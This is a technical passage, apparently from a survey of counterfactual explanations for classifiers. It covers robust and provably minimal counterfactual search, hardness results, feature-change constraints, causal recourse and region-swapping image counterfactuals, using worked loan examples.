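The main objection to sparse counterfactuals is that they are fragile. They tend to stop close to the decision boundary, and they keep most of the feature values of someone the model refused, so a small mishap or a new model can invalidate them.

To test the effect of changing the model, Brughmans and colleagues took counterfactuals made for a neural network and gave them to a random forest trained on the same data. The forest gave the same new decision for 94.3% of the unaltered neighbours, 81.3% of the plausibility version's counterfactuals and 68.3% of the sparsity version's. Part of the neighbours' advantage comes from requiring that the neural network classify them correctly, since a very similar method without that requirement reached 85.6%.

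Virgolin and Fracaros keep the model fixed and study changes in the person's circumstances. They separate the features to change from the features to keep, because problems in the two groups have different remedies.

For the features to change, the danger is a setback, a shift back towards the original value. Any setback invalidates an optimal counterfactual, because if the applicant could fall short of the target and still get the loan, the point she reached would be a nearer counterfactual and the first one wouldn't be optimal. She can always repair a setback by going further in the same direction. If she reaches £43,000 instead of £45,000, she needs another £2,000.

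One can therefore add the largest likely setback to the cost of each option before choosing. In Virgolin and Fracaros's medical example, treating a vitamin deficiency costs 3 and treating blood pressure costs 4, but setbacks could add 2.5 and 1. The totals are 5.5 and 5, so treating blood pressure becomes the cheaper option. (Their caption draws the opposite conclusion from the same numbers.)

Shifts in the features meant to stay the same are harder to correct, because continuing the planned change may not make up for them. If the applicant's debt rises by £2,000, she can still get the loan by earning £46,000. But if the bank stopped making such loans when inflation was high, a rise in inflation could mean she was refused whatever she earned. Virgolin and Fracaros sample 64 random combinations of shifts, measure how many keep the new decision, and penalise counterfactuals that often lose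 it. Checking only the largest shifts wouldn't be enough, because a smaller one may reverse the new decision when a larger one doesn't.

This separation answers part of the objection to sparsity but also strengthens the objection. A shorter list of changes leaves more features to keep unchanged, and shifts in those features take more effort to check and are sometimes impossible to repair. However, shifts in features that the model ignores do no harm.

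A search that ignores robustness seldom finds the most robust counterfactual. Virgolin and Fracaros compared the best counterfactual from an ordinary search with the best from a search that allowed for both kinds of shift. With random forests, and a tolerance of 5% of each numeric feature's range, the two matched in 54% of cases on housing data, 27% on credit data, 26% on productivity data, 6% on reoffending data and none on income data. A mismatch shows only that the searches returned different counterfactuals, and the ordinary one may still work after a shift.

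An unneeded change can still help if the applicant falls short on a needed one. In the earlier counterfactual "£46,000 income and £8,000 debt", the £2,000 cut in debt is spurious. But if the applicant's income reaches only £44,500, the lower debt gives her a score of 0.51, just enough for approval, while her old debt would leave her at 0.49. More years at her address would not help in this way. An explanation of the refusal should still leave out the debt cut, since presenting it as a requirement would be false. Advice to the applicant can include it as a safety margin: an income of £45,000 is enough, and paying off £2,000 of debt would make up for falling £1,000 short.

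## Exact search and proofs of minimality

For the applicant with two address records, pruning kept three changes, although proof of income alone would have won approval. Testing every combination of changes would rule out such failures, but thirty changes have more than a billion combinations. Even a complete test would show only that no changes can be dropped while the others keep their proposed values. Different values might flip the decision with fewer changes. The applicant told to reach an income of £44,000 and reduce their debt, for example, would also be approved with an income of £45,000 and no change to the debt. Because income can take any value, a proof has to cover all values at once, which normally requires access to the model itself and not just its answers.

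### Turning a model into constraints

A mixed-integer program consists of linear constraints and a linear cost to minimise, with some variables restricted to whole numbers. For the invented bank's formula, let p be the rise in income and q the cut in debt, in thousands of pounds. Two switches, s and t, record whether income and debt change at all. The refused applicant needs another 0.3 points, so the problem is

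$$\min\ s+t \quad\text{subject to}\quad 0.02p+0.01q\ge 0.3,\quad 0\le p\le 100s,\quad 0\le q\le 10t,\quad s,t\in\{0,1\}$$

A switch at 0 forces its change to be 0. The 100 is a generous cap on the rise in income, and the 10 is all the debt she has. Clearing the debt adds only 0.1, so s must be 1. With s = 1 and t = 0, a rise of £15,000 is enough, so the minimum is one change, and it has to be income. Turning on a switch for years at her address would increase the objective without helping to meet the constraint, so no optimal solution would do it.

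A decision tree needs variables for its leaves, the end points that give the decision. The lender with the address records approves if c = 1 and a = b, where c is proof of income and a and b are the two addresses. Written as a tree, this rule has two approving leaves, one for (0,0,1) and one for (1,1,1). Let z₁ and z₂ be 1 if the counterfactual ends at that leaf. The applicant starts at (0,0,0), so the number of changes is a + b + c:

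$$\begin{aligned}\min\ & a+b+c\\ \text{subject to}\ & z_1+z_2=1\\ & z_1\le c,\quad z_1\le 1-a,\quad z_1\le 1-b\\ & z_2\le c,\quad z_2\le a,\quad z_2\le b\\ & a,b,c,z_1,z_2\in\{0,1\}\end{aligned}$$

The first constraint requires the decision to be an approval, and the others make the features match the chosen leaf. Pruning could not get below the three changes that z₂ requires, but choosing z₁ requires only one.

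A solver can prove that one change is the minimum without trying every input. It first lets the variables take fractional values, which makes the problem much easier and can lower the minimum cost but not raise it. Here the minimum stays at 1, so no whole-number solution can cost less. When the fractional minimum is lower than the cost of the best solution so far, the solver splits the problem, for example into a = 0 and a = 1, and discards any part that can't beat that solution. If it runs out of time, it still has a bound. For example, it may have found a solution with four changes and proved that at least three are needed.

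In a forest, the scores of the chosen leaves must add up to a total that gives the target decision. The leaves must also be consistent, so one tree can't put the applicant's income above £40,000 while another puts it below £35,000. Parmentier and Vidal (2021), in *Optimal Counterfactual Explanations in Tree Ensembles*, used one yes-or-no variable for each level of a tree instead of one for each leaf, and found counterfactuals for forests of hundreds of trees within seconds. Khouna, Emine and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Counterfactual Search in Tree Ensembles*, cut each numeric feature into intervals at the thresholds that the trees use. All incomes within an interval reach the same leaves, so a finite search covers every possible income.

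One can also write the problem in logic, as a list of hard statements that must be true and soft statements that may be false but carry a penalty if they are. For the lender, the hard statements are that c is 1 and that a equals b. The soft statements are that each feature keeps its original value, with a penalty of 1 for each feature that changes. Only the soft statement that c keeps its original value has to be false.

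Khouna and colleagues compared these approaches on ten datasets, mostly with ensembles of 100 trees, minimising L1 distance. The logic encoding was fastest when each tree cast a single vote but performed poorly when trees contributed numerical scores. On forests with numerical scores, their own program, which works with the intervals, took a median of 1.4 to 11.6 seconds per counterfactual, depending on the dataset, compared with 5.8 to 61.9 seconds for Parmentier and Vidal's.

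A counterfactual with the exact minimum L1 distance is always irreducible, because undoing an unneeded change would bring it closer to the original input. It may not have the fewest changes, but both programs can minimise the number of changes instead of the distance.

### Subset-minimal and fewest changes

*Declarative Approaches to Counterfactual Explanations for Classification* (Bertossi, 2020) gives a three-feature classifier for which an irreducible answer is not the shortest one. The factual input is (0,1,1), and its label counts as a refusal in the table.

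| Input | Features changed | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 0,1,1 | none | refuse |
| 1,1,1 | 1 | refuse |
| 0,0,1 | 2 | approve |
| 0,1,0 | 3 | refuse |
| 1,0,1 | 1, 2 | refuse |
| 1,1,0 | 1, 3 | approve |
| 0,0,0 | 2, 3 | refuse |
| 1,0,0 | 1, 2, 3 | approve |

Changing feature 2 alone is the shortest answer. Changing features 1 and 3 is subset-minimal, meaning that no smaller part of that set flips the decision, but it takes one more change. Changing all three features is neither shortest nor subset-minimal. If a search returned (1,0,0), which changes all three, pruning could undo only feature 2, because undoing 1 or 3 loses the approval. Pruning would therefore end at {1,3}, whatever order it tried the features in, and never find the one-change answer.

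Bertossi finds all these answers with a logic program. Its rules keep changing features until the decision is an approval, and they forbid a return to the original input. The solver returns all three counterfactuals, and adding a soft constraint against each changed feature leaves only the one with the fewest changes. Bertossi also scores each feature by dividing 1 by the size of the smallest subset-minimal set that contains it. Feature 2 scores 1, features 1 and 3 score ½, and a feature in no such set scores 0.

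### Certifying a whole region

The explanations that Ignatiev and colleagues propose guarantee the new decision for a whole region of inputs and not just for one point. Each consists of a counterfactual x′, which they call the witness, the set C of changed features, and the support K, the features that must keep their original values:

$$F(u)=F(x') \quad\text{for every input } u \text{ that agrees with } x' \text{ on } C\cup K$$

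Features that an explanation neither changes nor keeps are free. In a three-feature example, the answer is yes if a person has both features 1 and 2, or has feature 3. The person in the example has only feature 1. One explanation changes feature 2 and keeps feature 1, with the witness (1,1,0). Feature 3 is free because the answer is then yes whatever its value. If another program returned (1,1,1), this explanation would prove that the change to feature 3 was unneeded.

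The proof applies only to this way of flipping the decision. Adding feature 3 alone would also have produced a yes, and in that explanation features 1 and 2 are both free. A feature can therefore be free in one explanation and essential in another. Even for a single witness, the set K can depend on the order in which the program checks the features.

The program builds an explanation in three steps:

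1. Start with any input that gets a different decision, and list every feature as changeable.
2. For each feature in turn, fix it at its original value and check whether some values of the others still on the list flip the decision. If they do, take the feature off the list and use the solver's example as the new witness.
3. For each feature no longer on the list, check whether the new decision holds whatever value it takes, together with those already free. If it does, free it. Otherwise, keep it fixed.

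Step 2 resembles pruning, but the remaining features can take new values, so it can't get stuck in the same way. Starting from the lender's (1,1,1), fixing a at 0 makes the solver return (0,0,1), which leaves only c on the list. One pass is enough, because if a set of features can't flip the decision whatever values they take, no subset of it can. In step 3, neither address becomes free, since changing just one would make the records differ. The explanation is therefore to supply proof of income and leave both addresses unchanged.

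Ignatiev and colleagues computed such explanations for 3,755 decisions by boosted trees, taking 2.1 seconds on average, with a median of half a second. They compared this with listing all the counterfactuals that change the fewest features, which corresponds to Lewis's requirement that a conditional hold in every closest world. The listing did not finish within five minutes in 428 cases. With those cases counted as five minutes each, it took 51.9 seconds on average, with a median of 2.2. The cases that finished had a median of 19 closest counterfactuals, but one had 17,697. Finding every closest counterfactual is a larger task than finding one explanation, so the times reflect that difference more than the efficiency of either program.

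On average, 58% of the features were free for the boosted trees and 17% for small neural networks. The average for networks rose to 22% when the program moved the witness further from the decision boundary. These explanations are subset-minimal but not always the shortest. DiCE changed fewer features in about 13% of cases with trees and 20% with networks.

### When the search is hard

*On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI* (Artelt, Olsen and Tierney, 2026) collects what researchers have proved about finding a closest counterfactual. A problem is "tractable" if an algorithm can always solve it in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. If any NP-hard problem were tractable, P would equal NP, which most computer scientists think is false.

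| Model | Finding a closest counterfactual |
|---|---|
| Linear classifier | Tractable |
| Monotone classifier | Tractable |
| Single decision tree | Tractable |
| Nearest-neighbour classifier | NP-hard with yes-or-no features or L1 distance; tractable with Euclidean distance on continuous features |
| Neural network with ReLU units (a common type) | NP-hard |
| Ensemble of trees or of linear classifiers | NP-hard |

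For a single tree, a program can easily find the smallest number of feature changes by counting the changes needed to reach each approving leaf and taking the lowest count. This is hard for a forest because the program has to pick a leaf in every tree, and one input must be able to reach all of those leaves.

Artelt and colleagues show how hard it can be to find a counterfactual for a forest by encoding 3-SAT, a classic NP-hard problem, in the forest's trees. In 3-SAT, the task is to decide whether some assignment of true and false satisfies every clause in a list, where a clause looks like "x₁ is false, or x₂ is true, or x₃ is false". They turn each clause into a small tree that outputs 0 if the clause holds and a huge number if it doesn't. The tree for the example clause outputs the huge number only when x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0 and x₃ = 1. The forest averages its trees, so its score is 0 only if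 every clause holds. Finding a counterfactual with a score of 0 therefore solves the 3-SAT problem.

The same construction rules out good approximations. If the huge number is large enough, missing the target adds more than 2ᵖ times as much to Wachter and colleagues' objective as any possible set of changes, where p can be any polynomial in the size of the model. An algorithm that guaranteed a value within that factor of the best would have to hit the target whenever possible, and would again solve 3-SAT. Artelt and colleagues prove this for forests, neural networks with one hidden layer and nearest-neighbour models, all with yes-or-no features.

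In this construction, the hard part is finding any input that reaches the target. A bank that has already approved someone knows such an input, so the proof doesn't rule out a good approximation for that bank. The results also describe the worst case. Vidal and Ferry (2026) point out in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* that solvers for mixed-integer programs have become a thousand to a million times faster since the early 2000s, partly through better hardware. The timings for forests support their optimism. The evidence for neural networks is weaker, since the networks that Ignatiev and colleagues explained had at most 1,121 parameters.

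Artelt and colleagues suggest accepting a counterfactual with reasonable properties instead of searching for the closest one. Irreducibility is a good candidate. Checking whether a counterfactual with ten changes is irreducible takes at most 1,022 queries to the model, however complex the model is.

### Searching without seeing the model

An outside auditor may only be able to submit inputs and read the decisions. In that case, the obvious exact method is to try each change on its own, then every pair of changes, and so on. With 100 yes-or-no features, if the smallest set of changes that alters the decision has three changes, this can take 166,750 queries.

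Blanc, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *A query-optimal algorithm for finding counterfactuals*, do much better by assuming that the model is monotone, so that raising a feature can never turn an approval into a refusal. Their bound depends on the model's sensitivity S, which is the largest number of features that could each flip the decision alone, at any one input. In the five-feature loan example S is 3, because someone approved on features 1, 3 and 4 would lose the loan by losing any of them. With d features and a shortest answer of Δ changes, the algorithm finds all the shortest answers, with high probability, in

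$$S^{O(\Delta)}\cdot\log d$$

queries, where O(Δ) means at most a constant times Δ. Trying every combination takes about d to the power Δ.

Some decision tree represents the model exactly. That tree may be far too large to build, but the algorithm can work out just the branches it needs, and the paths are short when the model has low sensitivity. The factual input follows one path through the tree. If a single change flips the decision, it must be to a feature on that path, since otherwise the input would reach the same leaf. To find two changes, the algorithm alters one feature on the path, follows the new path and looks for the other change there.

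Blanc and colleagues also prove that, for some monotone models, any algorithm needs nearly this many queries. Searches that change one feature at a time, starting from inputs already tried, can need far more. If a model uses only one of 1,000 features, such a search may need about 1,000 queries to find it, while a search that switches on half of the remaining candidates at a time needs ten.

The lender's model in the matching-addresses example isn't monotone, so the guarantee doesn't cover it. For monotone models, ordinary pruning already produces an irreducible counterfactual, but the algorithm finds one with the fewest changes. The result is theoretical, and the constants in the exponent could make the number of queries large in practice.

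### Minimal but implausible

These proofs concern only the model, so a provably minimal change can still describe a case that rarely occurs. Khouna and colleagues checked their optimal counterfactuals with an isolation forest, a set of random trees that detects outliers by how few splits separate them from other cases. They set it to flag 10% of the training data as outliers. Only 18% of the optimal counterfactuals avoided being flagged on a dataset of seeds and 22% on one of breast cancer cases, compared with 96% on census income data.

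Adding the outlier test as a constraint made every counterfactual pass it and raised their program's median times to between 9 and 43 seconds. In theory, the search can take much longer. Artelt and colleagues report that finding a counterfactual for even a linear classifier is NP-hard if a neural network is used to determine which cases are plausible.

The constraint also changes what the solver proves. An optimal counterfactual found without it contains only changes needed to alter the decision. Adding the constraint can require further changes just to pass the outlier test, so the provably closest plausible counterfactual can include a change to a feature that the model ignores.

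## Limiting which features may change

An outlier test restricts a search to cases that resemble real ones. The search can also limit how each feature may change, so that no counterfactual makes an applicant younger or changes her country of birth. These limits make a counterfactual easier to act on but not necessarily a better explanation, because a decision may depend on features a person can't change and not on ones she can. For example, the refused applicant can stay longer at her address, but the bank's formula ignores that feature, while race affected the network's predictions for the Black law students, who could not change it.

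### How the limits enter the search

A limit can fix a feature at its original value, let it move in only one direction, or keep it within a range. *Counterfactual Training* explains that any gradient-based search over the features themselves can apply all three limits. An exact solver needs an extra constraint for each.

| Limit | Example | In a gradient search | In an exact solver |
|---|---|---|---|
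| Fixed value | Country of birth | Set the feature's gradient to zero | Require x′ᵢ = xᵢ |
| One direction | Age | Set the gradient to zero whenever the step would lower the age | Require x′ᵢ ≥ xᵢ |
| Range | Debt of £0 to £50,000 | After each step, move a value outside the range back to the nearest end | Require 0 ≤ x′ᵢ ≤ 50 |

Setting a gradient to zero works only if the feature starts at its original value. Wachter and colleagues' search starts from random values, so a fixed feature would keep whatever random value it happened to get. Arefeen, Soumma and Ghasemzadeh (2026), in *RealAC*, avoid this problem by copying the original values back:

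$$x'_i = m_i\,x_i + (1-m_i)\,\hat{x}_i$$

Here x̂ᵢ is the value that a neural network proposes for feature i, and the mask value mᵢ is 1 if the feature is frozen and 0 if it is free. Users can set the mask themselves, for example to freeze a job that they don't want to leave. Restoring the original values of frozen features can undo the new decision, so one has to query the model after this step.

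The allowed range for each feature often comes from the training data, as in Wachter and colleagues' diabetes experiment. These ranges can exclude a debt of minus £20,000, but not an impossible combination of values, such as a six-year-old with a doctorate.

Every limit on which features may change removes candidate counterfactuals, so the nearest one left may be farther from the input, or none may be left. Arefeen and colleagues tested this on a simulated dataset with 13 features. As they froze more features, the counterfactuals moved farther from the factual inputs and fewer of them reached the target decision, although the results remained good with up to six features frozen.

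### When the decisive feature is off limits

Suppose the invented bank added 0.3 to the score of anyone born in the country. The refused applicant, who was born abroad, has an income of £30,000 and a debt of £10,000, and still scores 0.2. If she had been born in the country, with the same finances, she would have scored 0.5 and got the loan. This counterfactual changes only one feature.

Now suppose the program cannot change her country of birth and can raise her income by at most £10,000, which its designers consider realistic within a year. An income of £40,000 brings her score to 0.4, and clearing her debt adds the remaining 0.1. The program's explanation is therefore that she would have got the loan with £10,000 more income and no debt. Both changes are necessary, since she would be refused the loan with only one of them, and a solver could prove that no permitted counterfactual changes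 fewer features. But the explanation leaves out the fact that the bank would have approved someone with her finances who was born in the country.

If the program could raise her income by only £5,000, it would find no counterfactual, because she would score 0.4 even with her debt cleared. Someone might then conclude that she was far from approval, although changing a single feature would get her approved.

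The applicant therefore needs two searches. One must be free to change her country of birth, so that she can find out why the bank refused her and whether she has grounds for a complaint. The other must leave that feature fixed, so that she can find out what to do next. Wachter and colleagues recognise the opposite danger, that a single counterfactual may involve only correct facts that the person can't change in time, even if changing something else would also have worked. A mask works well for a counterfactual meant as advice, but a person should also receive other counterfactuals.

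### One action, several changed features

Limits on single features also ignore how features affect one another. If someone gets more education, their income may rise, and then their savings. *Algorithmic Recourse* (Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera, 2020) argues that advice should therefore consist of actions, and that a program should work out what else each action would change.

To do this they use a structural causal model, a set of equations that gives each variable in terms of its causes and a remainder U for everything else. In their example, people save 30% of their salary. With an invented equation for education added, the model is:

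$$E = U_E, \qquad S = 5E + U_S, \qquad B = 0.3\,S + U_B$$

E is years of education, S is salary and B is bank balance, with both amounts in thousands of dollars. The bank approves anyone for whom S + 5B is at least 225 and ignores education. An applicant with 14 years of education, a salary of $75,000 and a balance of $25,000 reaches only 200. To predict what two more years of education would do for her, the program takes three steps:

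1. Work out her remainders from the facts. Her salary is 5 more than 5 × 14, so U_S is 5. Her balance is 2.5 more than 0.3 × 75, so U_B is 2.5.
2. Replace the equation for education with E = 16.
3. Recalculate the rest with the same remainders. Her salary becomes 5 × 16 + 5 = 85, and her balance becomes 0.3 × 85 + 2.5 = 28.

She now reaches 85 + 5 × 28 = 225, and the bank approves her. Several other plans also bring her exactly to 225:

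| Plan | Actions | Features changed |
|---|---|---|
| Raise her salary to $100,000 and keep her balance at $25,000 | 2 | 1 |
| Raise her balance to $30,000 | 1 | 1 |
| Raise her salary to $85,000 and let her balance follow | 1 | 2 |
| Get two more years of education and let the rest follow | 1 | 3 |

An ordinary search treats the first plan as a single change. In this model it takes two actions: raising her salary to $100,000 and spending the extra $7,500 that would otherwise bring her balance to $32,500. In practice she would let the balance grow, and then she would need a salary increase of only $10,000 instead of $25,000.

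The last plan shows how advice and explanation can differ. The change in education is spurious as an explanation of the refusal, because the bank's rule ignores it. Pruning would correctly remove it and keep the changes in salary and balance, which are both necessary. But education is the only part of the plan she has to act on, so a pruned counterfactual can give the right reasons for a decision while leaving out what the person has to do.

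Karimi and colleagues replace the search for the nearest counterfactual with

$$A^{*} \in \arg\min_{A}\ \text{cost}(A;\,x) \quad\text{subject to}\quad h(x_A) \neq h(x)$$

where A is a set of actions, x_A is the person's situation after those actions and their effects, and h is the model's decision. They minimise the cost of the actions, which need not be their number. Two years of education could well cost her more than saving another $5,000.

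Ignoring side effects can also make advice fail. In another example from Karimi and colleagues, a team wants a better rice harvest, and a counterfactual recommends a field at a higher altitude. But every 100 metres lowers the temperature by about 1°C, which could cancel the benefit. They prove that if the features named in a counterfactual affect other features, changing only the named ones isn't guaranteed to produce that counterfactual.

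### Do explanations need a causal model?

The equations are hard to get right. If the applicant saves only 10% of any rise, a salary of $85,000 brings her balance to $26,000 and her total to 215, so the bank refuses her again. *On the Fairness of Causal Algorithmic Recourse* (2020) acknowledges that in practice nobody knows the causal model and that researchers must infer it from data and assumptions. Some methods therefore look for actions that are highly likely, rather than certain, to succeed.

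Wachter and colleagues argued in 2017 that counterfactual explanations can be useful without a causal model. They note that such a model is difficult to build and to explain to a lay audience, and they suspect that it may be irrelevant to what the person receiving the explanation wants to know. They accept that experts, such as doctors choosing a treatment for a patient at risk, might benefit from one.

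This argument works well for explaining and contesting a decision. Suppose the applicant earns $100,000 but the bank mistakenly recorded $75,000. Correcting the record doesn't change her balance, so "with a salary of $100,000 you would have been approved" is the information she needs. If the record is right and she is hoping for a raise, the same statement overstates the salary she needs by $15,000, because a raise would also increase her balance.

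### Learning the connections from data

Some recent programs try to learn how features depend on one another. DANCE, the program presented in *Actionable and diverse counterfactual explanations incorporating domain knowledge and plausibility constraints*, represents the connections as a graph with arrows between features. Experts can supply the arrows, or an algorithm can estimate them from the data. The program then predicts each feature from those with arrows pointing to it, and penalises a counterfactual by the squared difference between its values and the predictions:

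$$L = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}\Bigl(x'_i - \sum_{p \to i} w_{p \to i}\,x'_p\Bigr)^2$$

Unlike the structural model above, this formula doesn't preserve a person's own remainder. The applicant's bank balance is $2,500 more than 30% of her salary. The penalty would push it towards the usual amount for her salary, although nothing about her situation requires that.

The paper compares eight methods on 140 datasets, with graphs learned from the data. DANCE did significantly better than the others on plausibility and on the number of features changed, but the plausibility score used the same formula that DANCE minimises. A comparison of DANCE with and without the penalty was more informative. With the penalty, plausibility was about 20% higher, but the counterfactuals changed more features, because altering one feature led to changes in those connected to it. Some of those changes may be sensible consequences,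 but the test doesn't show whether they were needed to change the decision.

The developers also used DANCE at an email marketing company to suggest improvements to campaigns that a model rated as poor. Marketing experts supplied the graph. A mask prevented changes to a campaign's topic, links and images, but allowed changes to features such as the sending time and the wording of the subject line. For one cosmetics campaign, the program recommended sending at 8 a.m. instead of 11 a.m. and removing percentages and emojis from the subject line.

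DANCE found a successful change for 3,248 of 5,000 poorly rated campaigns, or 65%. Most of its suggestions changed only one feature, most often the sending hour. The mask ruled out any suggestion about the content, so this doesn't prove that bad timing was the main reason for the poor ratings. The model was also right only 67% of the time, and success was measured by its ratings, not by whether more people opened the emails.

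RealAC uses mutual information, which measures how much knowing one feature reduces uncertainty about another. It can detect curved relationships, such as the one between sleep and mental performance, where both too little and too much sleep impair performance. RealAC estimates the mutual information between every pair of continuous features in a batch of factual inputs, then trains its network to produce counterfactuals in which each pair has similar mutual information.

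On the Adult income data, 98% of RealAC's counterfactuals were valid. It scored 0.84 for preserving dependencies, compared with 0.77 for the next best method. But its counterfactuals were farther from the factual inputs, with an average distance of 1.61 compared with 0.52 for NICE, partly because RealAC changed categories more often. Arefeen and colleagues acknowledge that it isn't designed to limit the number of changes. It can also miss exact rules, such as the requirement that two features add to 100.

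Mutual information is symmetric, which is a more basic limitation when giving advice. Its value is the same whether education raises income or income pays for education, so an applicant can't use it to decide which of the two to act on. And since it describes a whole batch, a good score doesn't guarantee that any one person's counterfactual makes sense.

### Writing the rules by hand

The alternative is to state what may change. *PACE* (Iakovets, Samarathunga and colleagues, 2026) does this for a model that predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. Its rules fix age and sex, let education move by one level, restrict occupation changes to a list of permitted switches, and let weekly hours change by up to ten. The program tries every permitted single change, then every permitted pair, and so on. Each rule concerns only one feature, so undoing a change is always allowed. The program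 would therefore already have found any smaller set of changes that worked, which makes its counterfactuals irreducible.

The table gives some of the results for 1,000 people. The last column counts only the cases where the method found a counterfactual.

| Method | Changed the decision | Obeyed the rules | Features changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| PACE | 24.0% | 100% | 1.2 |
| DiCE | 74.2% | 4.2% | 2.0 |
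| Random search without rules | 77.8% | 2.7% | 1.7 |

PACE obeys the rules by design, so it finds no counterfactual for three people in four. The rules affect the success rate more than the search method does. When Iakovets and colleagues gave a random search the same rules and tested both programs on 200 people, each succeeded in 29.5% of cases with the same average number of changes. Loosening the rules in stages to allow larger changes in education, occupation and hours raised the success rate of an exhaustive search from 24% to 83%.

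A method can also score perfectly for obeying the rules and still produce implausible counterfactuals if the rules are flawed. The published list lets education go down as well as up, so a counterfactual in which someone with a master's degree has only a bachelor's counts as plausible.

*FCx* (Markou, Kalogeraki and Gunopulos, 2026) combines hand-written rules with learned connections between features. The network can't alter immutable features such as race, because the program leaves them out and copies them back afterwards. One version adds the rule that age must not fall, and another adds the rule that if education rises, age must rise too. Both versions also use an algorithm to find which features are connected, and encourage those features to vary together.

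The copying is exact, but the rules about age are enforced only by a penalty during training, so the network can still break them. On the Adult data, all of the first version's counterfactuals were valid, but a quarter of them made the person younger. A search that never lowered the age would have avoided this. On the other three datasets, between 91% and 94% of that version's counterfactuals obeyed its rule. In the version with two linked features, the learned connections raised the share that obeyed its rule from 81% to 83% on the Adult data and from 71% to 84% on a larger census dataset.

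Markou and colleagues also penalise the number of changes, but on the Adult data FCx still changed more than four of the nine features on average, compared with 3.5 for DiCE. The rule linking education and age reflects the fact that nobody gets a degree without growing older, but if a model ignores age, the rule adds an irrelevant change of age to every counterfactual that raises education. It would be better to report the extra years as the time the plan takes, not as a reason for the decision.

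### Training the model to rely less on fixed features

Masks and rules leave the model as it is, so a model that relies heavily on age will still do so even if no explanation mentions age. *Counterfactual Training* changes the model instead. It pairs each counterfactual generated during training with a real case from the target class. It then adjusts the model to score the real case higher for that class and the counterfactual lower, unless the two are already alike.

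To protect a fixed feature such as age, the program copies the counterfactual's age into the real case before comparing the two. Because their ages then match, this part of the training can't teach the model to use age, and the model learns to rely more on the features that still differ. The paper proves that this lowers a linear classifier's relative sensitivity to the protected feature if the data in each class follow a normal distribution with uncorrelated features, the classes have the same spread, and at least one unprotected feature helps to tell them apart. The model can still learn to use age through the ordinary part of its training.

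The paper tested neural networks on nine datasets by fixing the protected features and measuring how far counterfactuals had to move. The distance was 18% shorter on average than with ordinary training. It was clearly shorter on six datasets and clearly longer on two. The table gives the results for the four real tabular datasets, where the protected feature was an age. The sensitivity figures are medians from a method that divides the model's output among the features.

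| Dataset | Change in distance | Sensitivity to age, ordinary training | Sensitivity to age, counterfactual training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult income | No clear change | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| California housing | −44% | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Credit card default | +18% | 0.20 | 0.00 |
| Give Me Some Credit | −66% | 0.16 | 0.71 |

Counterfactual distance and sensitivity to age can disagree. On the credit card data, the model stopped using age but counterfactuals became more distant, probably because the training also pushes them to be more realistic. On Give Me Some Credit, counterfactuals came much closer while sensitivity to age more than quadrupled. The paper suggests that the data may not meet the assumptions of the proof, that other parts of the training may outweigh the protection, or that the sensitivity measure may not suit this dataset. Closer counterfactuals with age held fixed therefore don't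 prove that the model relies less on age.

Counterfactuals also became harder to find in some cases. With age fixed, the share that reached the target decision fell from 99% to 70% on the Adult data and from 100% to 74% on the credit card data, although the paper notes that longer searches can raise these figures.

The main weakness the paper admits is proxies, features that carry much the same information as a protected one. A lender might protect age but leave the length of an applicant's credit history unprotected, because credit history can change. The model could then rely on credit history instead of age, and a 20-year-old would learn that she needed 15 years of credit history. The paper also warns that a lender could misuse the method by steering its model towards features that some groups find harder to change, such as education or type of employment.

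## Images: keeping edits to the part that matters

A mask can hold a loan applicant's age fixed because age is a single feature with a clear meaning. But a classifier receives a photograph as pixel values. A colour image 256 pixels wide and high has 196,608 of them, and no single value represents a beak or a branch. Searching for the smallest pixel change that alters the label usually produces an adversarial example, in which the changes look like faint noise or are invisible.

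An explanation has to show which part of the picture mattered. In *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers*, Bender, Herrmann and colleagues (2025) give the example of a face on the border between smiling and serious. They argue that a decisive change to the mouth explains more than faint changes to a combination of unrelated pixels with the same effect. To make a decisive change, a program must replace many pixels together so that they still look like a mouth. It can copy the replacement from another photograph or get it from a generative model, which has learned from many images what photographs look like. Both methods may also change other parts of the picture.

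### Swapping parts between photographs

Goyal, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Counterfactual Visual Explanations*, copied from a second photograph, I′, that the classifier already assigns to the target class. An image classifier first turns a photograph into a coarse grid of cells, each a list of numbers describing one area, and then decides from the grid. Their program swaps cells of this grid:

$$f(I^*) = (1-a)\circ f(I) + a\circ P f(I')$$

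Here f(I) is the grid for the factual input, a has a 1 for every cell to replace and a 0 for every cell to keep, and P determines which cell of I′ goes where. The aim is to flip the decision by replacing as few cells as possible. Trying every combination would take too long, so the program tries every one-cell swap, keeps the one that raises the target's probability most, and repeats this until the decision flips. On a 7 by 7 grid, the first round tests 2,401 swaps.

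On photographs of 200 bird species, the program needed an average of 7.4 swaps for a random target species and 5.3 for a similar one. The best first swap used regions on the birds, not the background, 97% of the time. But the two regions in a swap showed the same body part only 20% of the time. In one example, the program replaced a bird's head with another bird's long legs. Like NICE, it never undoes a change, so some early swaps may be unnecessary by the end. The result is a grid of numbers rather than an image, and the composite pictures that Goyal and colleagues show only approximate it.

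Vandenhende, Mahajan and colleagues (2022), in *Making Heads or Tails*, added a requirement that the swapped parts match in meaning. They use a second network, trained without labels, that tends to give similar numbers to cells showing the same body part. From these numbers their program estimates how likely it is that two cells match, and it picks the swap with the highest value of

$$\log p_{\text{target}} + 0.4\,\log p_{\text{match}}$$

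Suppose that replacing a head with legs raises the target's probability to 0.3, with a match probability of 0.01. Replacing it with another head raises the target's probability to only 0.2, but with a match probability of 0.3. The total is −3.05 for the legs and −2.09 for the head, so the program chooses the head, which has the higher total. It can also choose cells from several photographs of the target species. The table shows the effect of each addition on the bird photographs.

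| Version | Swaps needed | Same part in both photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Goyal and colleagues' method | 5.5 | 8.3% |
| With matching | 6.8 | 22.0% |
| With several photographs | 3.5 | 13.8% |
| With both (final version) | 3.9 | 35.3% |

The first row differs from Goyal and colleagues' own figures because Vandenhende and colleagues chose the pairs of species differently. Matching alone made the swaps easier to understand but increased their number. Having more photographs to copy from reduced it. On photographs of dogs, the final version needed slightly more swaps than the original method, 6.6 against 6.3. The fewest changes can therefore differ from the most intelligible ones. *Semantic Prioritization in Visual Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) continues this work and argues that similarity between regions is not enough to tie the swaps to the object in the picture.

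### Editing with a diffusion model

Most recent methods generate the new pixels with a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise from images. The training images are mixtures of a clean image x and random noise ε:

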